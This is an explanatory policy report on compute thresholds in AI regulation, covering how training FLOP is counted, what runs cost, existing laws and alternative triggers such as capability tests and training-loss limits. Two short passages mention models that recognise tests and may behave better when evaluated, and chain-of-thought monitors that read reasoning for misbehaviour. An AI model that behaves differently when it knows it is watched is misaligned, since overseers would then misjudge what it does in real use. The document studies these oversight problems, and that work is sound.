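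Harmless models caught by a compute threshold can be cleared on further scrutiny, but a dangerous model that falls below it is never examined. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly low, as long as the duties it triggers are light. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, at and below the frontier, which they placed between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024. At that time, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered only future models, and Grok-3 crossed it within a year.

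They also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright just as a large one can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts several of the same arguments for compute but advises against using it alone, partly because developers have been shifting compute from training to inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing threshold laws attaches duties to inference compute.

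### What goes into the count

"Training compute" can mean several different totals. Suppose that a company builds a model with 80 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. (All the figures are invented.) Its compute falls into four parts:

- **Pretraining** on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (80 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Synthetic data.** An older model with 100 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes 1.0 × 10^24. The company keeps the best fifth for pretraining and discards the rest, so the text it keeps accounts for only 0.2 × 10^24.
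- **Reinforcement learning** on 4 trillion tokens of attempts. Writing the attempts and then training on them takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.56 × 10^24 in all.
- **Later fine-tuning.** After release, another company trains the model on a further 0.5 trillion tokens, which takes 0.24 × 10^24.

| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
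| Pretraining and all synthetic data | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining, the synthetic data that was kept, and RL | 9.96 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining, all synthetic data, and RL | 10.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| All of these and later fine-tuning | 11.0 × 10^24 | Yes |

The model is the same in the first four rows. Whether it exceeds the threshold depends on whether the total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating text that the company discarded. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) would count the discarded text, because the company had to generate it to find the text worth keeping, and would put this model above the threshold.

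Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute, because the published scaling laws described pretraining, later stages usually added only about 1% to the compute, and repeating the count after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. Repeating the count would still be impractical, but the argument from scaling laws is weaker now that researchers have published scaling curves for RL, and the 1% figure no longer holds for models with a long RL stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that in small models the best share of compute for RL rises with model size, from about 20% to about 28%. In the invented model, RL accounts for 24% of the compute used before release.

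Later fine-tuning raises the question of who is responsible. If the law ignored discarded text, the first company would finish just below the threshold, at 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second company's modest addition would take the model over it. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem for models whose parameters anyone can download, and suggested some minimal requirements for releasing such models even when their compute is one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

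### What a threshold-sized run costs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the two best-known thresholds into dollars in 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed H100 chips that cost $2 an hour and ran at 40% of their top speed with 8-bit numbers:

(2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50% for faults and failed runs, which brings the total to $104 million.

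Prices for late 2026 are harder to find, but Thomson's final training run provides an estimate. It cost less than $450,000, or about $2.40 per chip-hour if all 368 chips ran for the full three weeks. A B200 performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so at 40% of top speed it performs 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

| Estimate | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, H100 chips | $7 million | $69 million |
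| 2024, with Clark's allowance for failures | $10 million | $104 million |
| 2026, B200 chips | $3 million | $33 million |
| 2026, with the same allowance | $5 million | $50 million |

The 2026 figures are rough because they rest on one company's costs, and they would roughly double with 16-bit numbers. But they fit the longer trend. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of compute per dollar every 2.1 years, which would have cut Clark's $69 million to about $28 million by now.

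These amounts cover only the final run. Chen and colleagues estimate that developing Thomson cost about $40 million in total, mostly for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. The final run accounted for about 1% of that. A developer that trains a model from scratch with 10^25 FLOP will probably also spend far more than $3 million. Most university groups and small start-ups therefore still fall below the threshold, but fewer will each time the price of compute falls.

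## Compute thresholds in law

Governments mainly use two thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in American rules and South Korea. A threshold's effect also depends on which compute counts, which developers are exempt and what the others have to do.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting only floating-point operations might have let developers avoid the threshold by switching to integers. The order didn't say which stages of training counted.

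For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Such models are much smaller than chatbots but could help someone design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times this threshold.

Companies that were developing a model above either threshold, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size reaches the general threshold in about a month:

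10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later. The general threshold may have led companies to report training runs in progress, but it probably never applied to a released model. Its main effect was on later legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills often use a high compute threshold inspired by the order, along with a test of cost or revenue.

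### The European presumption

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and doesn't use the term "frontier model". The regulated models are mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). This total includes all compute used before release to make the model more capable, such as for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

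A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it must supply evidence that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission can reject that evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its abilities, the size of its training set and its number of users. For example, having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as a sign of high impact on the market.

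Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the models and the hardware they run on.

These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

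The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The Act requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Above it, a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must have basic documentation and a copyright policy. The guidelines accept compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the main threshold.

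Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Thomson, the model that Thomson Reuters built on Qwen3.5, appears to be near the limit. If pretraining Qwen3.5 took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that is 1.2 × 10^24, and Thomson Reuters may have added about 1.3 × 10^24. Both figures are rough estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the company counts as the provider of a new model.

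### Two American rules that never took effect

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. If someone else fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the model would have remained the original developer's responsibility.

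The cost test would have raised the effective threshold as computing became cheaper. At Clark's 2024 price of $69 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. At late-2026 prices, it would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Besides reporting, SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

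In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a rule on exporting chips and model weights (parameters). Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and some close allies. The rule exempted weights anyone could already download, and private models less capable than the best downloadable one. The second exemption would have kept the rule roughly up to date, because more private models would have become exempt as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

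### The state laws and South Korea

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no cost test. The count includes operations used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes the developer makes.

Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. From 2027, a state agency must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, but only the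 legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version passed in June 2025 had a $100 million cost test and also covered some models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if that training cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. Rijo reports that the amended version of March 2026 has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours.

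South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Act leaves its compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A system that meets the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of covered systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

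Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is similar to the laws in California and New York. SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Added test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
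| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
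| US export rule | 10^26 | Weights not public, and model stronger than the best open one | Obtain a licence to export weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish safety framework and model reports, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
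| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Most advanced technology and serious potential effects | Manage risks and report to the ministry | In force since January 2026, without fines at first |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Large developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

No compute threshold already in law changed in 2026. New York's amendment changed the size test but left the compute threshold at 10^26. The European Commission has kept its threshold at 10^25 even though a growing number of models exceed it.

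### Why the thresholds differ tenfold

The two thresholds reflect different aims. GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The American order was meant for the next generation of models, so it set its threshold above the compute used for any existing model. The EU wanted its duties to cover the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold had to be below GPT-4's compute.

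With the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year, a tenfold difference is worth about 20 months:

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

The actual gap was similar. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Grok-3 followed 23 months later.

By June 2025, 12 developers had released 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures that Rijo cites. Far fewer are above 10^26. The European threshold covers GPT-4 and many of its successors, including some now well behind the frontier. The American threshold covers Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra, but misses most of the Claude models of 2026 if Anthropic's figures are right.

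In California, a company with even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and it has to publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. But the duties to report on individual models and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold.

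### The dispute over a federal threshold

Congress has not passed a compute threshold. Under an executive order of June 2026, the White House has instead set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls it "not-so 'voluntary'", because the government can threaten immediate export controls.

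When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it accepted 10^26 as a starting point. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law with a lower threshold. The law would cover a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

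The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that California's revenue test misses because they have little to sell yet. Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

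In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he argued that the leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25, and that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, according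 to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Such a law could then reduce competition for the leading companies it was meant to restrain.

The factor of 100 is right for the largest training runs, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the proposed threshold. But it is misleading as a measure of how far the threshold is from the frontier. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, they used less than ten times the threshold.

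The size test largely resolves the objection about small firms, because a start-up could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and still be exempt under Anthropic's framework if its AI revenue and research spending were low enough. In the near term, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would mostly add models from large companies, including a few companies whose models all fall between the two thresholds.

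Sacks's argument is stronger for the long run. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $3 million in computing, and the price keeps falling. Before long, almost any large software company that trains its own models could pass the compute test, and coverage would depend on the size test alone. Young companies can also quickly grow past $500 million in revenue. The coding company Cursor, founded in 2022, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. A company of that size can afford to test its models, but it may not be working near the frontier.

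How quickly the law would cover more companies also depends on who is responsible for a modified model, which Anthropic's framework doesn't specify. If a company that lightly fine-tunes an open model had to count the original developer's compute as its own, Sacks's prediction would come true much sooner. A rule like the EU's, which ignores modifications that use less than a third of the original compute, would exempt most of these companies. The agency could also raise the threshold at the yearly review, but only if the final law gives it that power.

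Anthropic's best argument for a threshold of 10^25 is that 10^26 misses some of the most capable models. McCandlish adds that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers. This makes it less likely that Anthropic chose 10^25 to burden rivals, although the company already does much of what the framework would require and so would have less to change.

The size test creates a different problem for Anthropic's position. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can be dangerous enough to need testing, it is no less dangerous when a small company trains it and lets anyone download the weights. Exempting small developers is a compromise between safety and cost that becomes harder to defend as training gets cheaper. The framework partly acknowledges this, saying that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make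 sense.

Many safety advocates are more concerned about what the bill would do once a model is covered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic has promised to revise that part.

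The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called their earlier 269-page discussion draft the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. The act would override the same state laws as Anthropic's draft but, unlike that draft, would set standards for evaluators. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

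### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Proposed international agreements use a much wider range of thresholds, partly because some of them aim to ban large training runs altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that give a number:

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above (FLOP) | Prohibited above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
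| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The strictest proposal would have prohibited GPT-4 and required monitoring for GPT-3. A limit of 10^27, at the lenient end, would still allow every model with a published compute estimate, though GPT-6 Astra is just below it.

Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP and monitor any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s. The two monitoring thresholds are consistent, since 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP.

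Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but that smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary buildings. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed limits, in about a month.

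## Where compute thresholds fail and what could replace them

A compute threshold is a useful legal filter only while training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. It has become a less reliable guide since October 2023, when the US executive order first used 10^26 FLOP. Some changes in how developers build models leave dangerous models below a fixed threshold, and others bring harmless models above it.

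### Less compute for the same ability

Suppose that a government chose 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 because it expected a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after t years a developer can reach the same ability with:

10^26 / 3^t FLOP

| October | Compute needed for the ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 | A new 10^26 run, in FLOP with 2023 methods |
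|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^28 |

The compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). At that rate, a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have produced the ability that worried the government in 2023 by the end of 2025. If 10^26 FLOP costs $33 million, the final training run for that ability would cost about $1.2 million by October 2026.

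The compute needed to reach a given level of ability may fall more slowly for small developers, because the largest measured gains in efficiency grew with the size of the training run. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may also fall at a different rate from that needed for general ability. But even supporters of compute-based rules expect a decline. Sastry and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that progress in hardware and software would over time erode many of the measures they discussed.

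### Ability that the count leaves out

Threshold laws count compute up to the end of training, but a model can gain ability afterwards by reasoning for longer or by working inside a program that gives it tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* describes a hypothetical ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model has to answer at once, but only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. A law with a threshold of 10^25 would cover only the first model, though people could do the same things with both.

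The second model would cost more per use. That offers some protection against criminals with little money, but not against a well-funded group or accidents inside a company that runs thousands of copies of its own model.

Small models can also learn from large ones, a process called distillation. Suppose that a model with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens of text written by a much larger model:

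6 × (10 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

If the larger model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, writing the text takes another 4 × 10^23 operations. The total is still more than 200 times smaller than 10^26, but it excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which is the source of most of the small model's ability. The small model will usually be weaker than its teacher, but by much less than the difference in compute suggests. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), in which the think tank Center for Data Innovation argues for redefining frontier models, warns that equally capable models may therefore face different rules.

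A single number also can't suit every kind of model, which is why the American order had a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Lawmakers could add thresholds for other fields, but they would need to know how much compute makes a model dangerous in each one, and in most fields nobody has measured this.

Some developers may also deliberately keep their models below a threshold, which would widen all of these gaps.

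### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. Its central claim, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker concluded that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

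One argument against compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so any number goes out of date. The other is that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, because risk also depends a lot on how people use a model. In 2024, lawmakers who proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations were also predicting danger at a scale nobody had yet observed, since no released model had passed it.

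Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these facts but dispute the conclusion. Heim and Koessler call the thresholds "one tool among many" and consider it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better, because compute is meant only as a first filter, supplemented by capability tests. To counter this defense, Hooker would need to show that compute picks out the wrong models, and showing that it correlates only loosely with risk isn't enough.

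A better argument for thresholds is that improved algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, so the most capable models should still come from the largest training runs. New dangerous abilities would then appear first in models above the threshold, where regulators are looking, and in smaller developers' models a year or two later. On this view, it doesn't matter much that existing abilities come to require less compute, as long as governments use the interval to prepare.

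This argument was fairly convincing until Anthropic disclosed that it had trained some of its 2026 frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. New abilities can evidently appear first below that level. Hooker's critique is therefore stronger against the American threshold now than when she made it, though it is weaker against the European one, which probably still covers most of those models.

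### How many models will cross the line

A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models far from the frontier. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models different thresholds would cover. They projected the total compute developers would have for training each year to 2028, divided it among large and small runs in proportions based on past years, and counted the runs above each threshold. Because their assumptions were uncertain, they gave a range as well as a middle estimate.

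| Threshold (FLOP) | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They also found that the count accelerates, with more new models crossing each threshold every year than the year before.

Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. To reach the median forecast three and a half years later, the total has to grow each year by a factor of:

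(165 / 33)^(1/3.5) ≈ 1.58

Growth of 58% a year is plausible, given that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. The low end of the range requires growth of 38% a year and the high end 89%. Epoch AI's count is also a minimum, because about half of notable models have no compute estimate.

For the higher threshold, the Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those figures gives 56 models at the end of 2028 if "by" means the end of the year, or 106 if it means the start. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 falls between the two. Both forecasts could easily be wrong for the same reason, though, because both depend on developers continuing to put their extra compute into large training runs. If more of it goes into experiments, or if other companies follow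 Anthropic's example, fewer models than forecast will cross 10^26 even as models' abilities keep improving.

Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules. The number of developers probably matters more, since a company that releases several models can reuse much of its safety work. Twelve developers made the 33 models in Epoch AI's count. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers. That is a lot for the close supervision lawmakers had in mind, but far fewer than the banks or drug companies that governments already regulate.

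### Thresholds that move

An obvious remedy is to change the number over time, but lawmakers first have to decide which way to move it. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall by two-thirds every year to keep up with better algorithms. If the aim is to supervise the few leading developers, it should rise about fourfold a year with the largest runs. After three years the two policies are far apart:

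3^3 × 4^3 = 27 × 64 = 1,728

Much of the argument over whether 10^25 is too low or 10^26 is too high comes from a difference in aims. Sacks wants a law for "true" frontier companies, which implies a rising threshold, while Anthropic wants to cover dangerous models that take less compute than before.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would meet this definition from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan for.

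In late 2026 the same rule would give a threshold of about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. This is almost the same as the American threshold, and it misses the same Claude models. If the largest run of 2027 were four times as big, the threshold would rise to 3.8 × 10^26 and miss more of them. A developer's duties for a model would also end when somebody trained a much larger one, although the older model would be as dangerous as before. That makes sense only if society's defences improve at the same pace. The rule also requires knowing how much compute the largest run used, which companies seldom publish.

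A regulator could instead adjust the threshold using its own judgement, as the European Commission can. This is the most flexible approach, but it gives developers less certainty and depends on officials acting in time.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on the abilities the laws are meant to address and to update it regularly. Of all the alternatives, this comes closest to measuring danger. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon gives the same result however the model acquired that ability, so cheaper training and distillation don't make the test obsolete. It can also account for inference, provided testers let the model reason for as long as a determined user would.

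However, test results come too late to decide a developer's duties before and during training. If every developer had to test their models, the law would burden thousands of people whose models are harmless. Exempting some of them requires another criterion, which brings compute back as the first filter.

Tests have become harder to interpret as models have improved. According to 机器之心, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, showed the most awareness of being tested of four recent Anthropic models. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can. Failing the task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, yet models that fail would be exempt from the law.

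### Revenue and research spending

How closely the law supervises an organisation often depends on its size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives two American examples. The Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties.

A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to exempt companies that can't afford to comply. Revenue is easy to check, companies know it before they train anything, and better algorithms don't affect it. But it is a poor way to find risky companies, because it is only weakly related to danger. Thomson Reuters earns billions of dollars a year, mostly from legal, tax and accounting products, and exceeds California's $500 million revenue threshold many times over. A laboratory that sells nothing would fall below the threshold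 even if it were building the most capable model in the world.

Research spending is a better guide than training compute because it also covers experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, researchers' salaries and running AI systems that do research. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research is probably near the frontier even if each of its final training runs is modest. However, a spending threshold can miss dangerous work by developers who spend little. Thomson cost about $40 million to develop, and a small company that started from somebody else's model could produce something dangerous for less.

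| Trigger | Stays meaningful as algorithms improve | Reflects gains from inference | Known before training | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | No | No | Yes | Capable models that took little compute |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Only for finding the largest developers | No | Roughly | Older models that remain dangerous |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes, if testers allow long reasoning | No | Models that nobody had to test |
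| Developer's revenue | Yes | No | Yes | Rich laboratories with no sales |
| Developer's research spending | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Cheap models built on other people's work |

The best argument for combining these measures is that they miss different things. The California report, which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request in 2025, recommended combining compute with other measures for most purposes, though it considered compute the most attractive of the measures based on cost. It considered thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's observed effects promising but hard to apply in practice, and was less enthusiastic about thresholds based on a developer's general size.

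The California report also advises lawmakers to choose thresholds to suit the outcome they want, since a law can use different thresholds for publishing information, paying for an outside assessment and reporting accidents. For example, a law could require developers to report planned training runs above a certain amount of compute, and require incident reports from anyone whose model has millions of users. The report recommends a way to update both the threshold values and the choice of measure.

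California's law, signed three months later, combines compute with revenue. This is simple, but both measures miss a small laboratory with an efficient method. Anthropic proposed a test that accepts either revenue or research spending alongside compute, which would fill part of that gap.

### A common limit on training loss

Existing laws use a threshold to decide which developers have duties. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using a different measure to set points at which companies would agree to stop.

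*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal. Developers would set limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After each milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

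According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers log-perplexity, the pretraining loss, because it covers a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a maximum the way test scores do, and can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

The proposal is urgent because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, along with models that are harder to audit and more aware of being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra and Denain fitted for 2026, the remaining distance would take:

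- to 0.70: 0.032 / 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years, or two and a half months;
- to 0.68: 0.052 / 0.156 ≈ 0.33 years, or four months.

At the slower rate of earlier years, it would take one and a half to two and a half years. Nobody can say what would happen within the window, and Pachocki doesn't claim to. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of loss.

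A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that it automatically accounts for better algorithms. When a better algorithm produces a stronger pretrained model from the same number of FLOP, the loss falls. Even Kaplan, who opposes relying on loss alone, calls it "a far better metric" of capability than total training compute (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

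### Whether companies can compare their losses

Manheim's objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models have less to predict at each step and a lower loss per token. Suppose that an OpenAI model has a loss of 0.76 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 760. If another company's tokenizer splits the same file into 1,300 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of:

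760 / 1,300 ≈ 0.58

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue, even though their models are equally good. The published figures are even harder to compare because they come from different texts. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's chart, so a reader unaware of this difference could conclude that Anthropic passed Pachocki's window years ago.

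Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, as long as everyone uses the same text. Manheim accepted that the wording allowed for an adjustment but thought that anyone attempting a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave competitors to explain why it needed adjusting.

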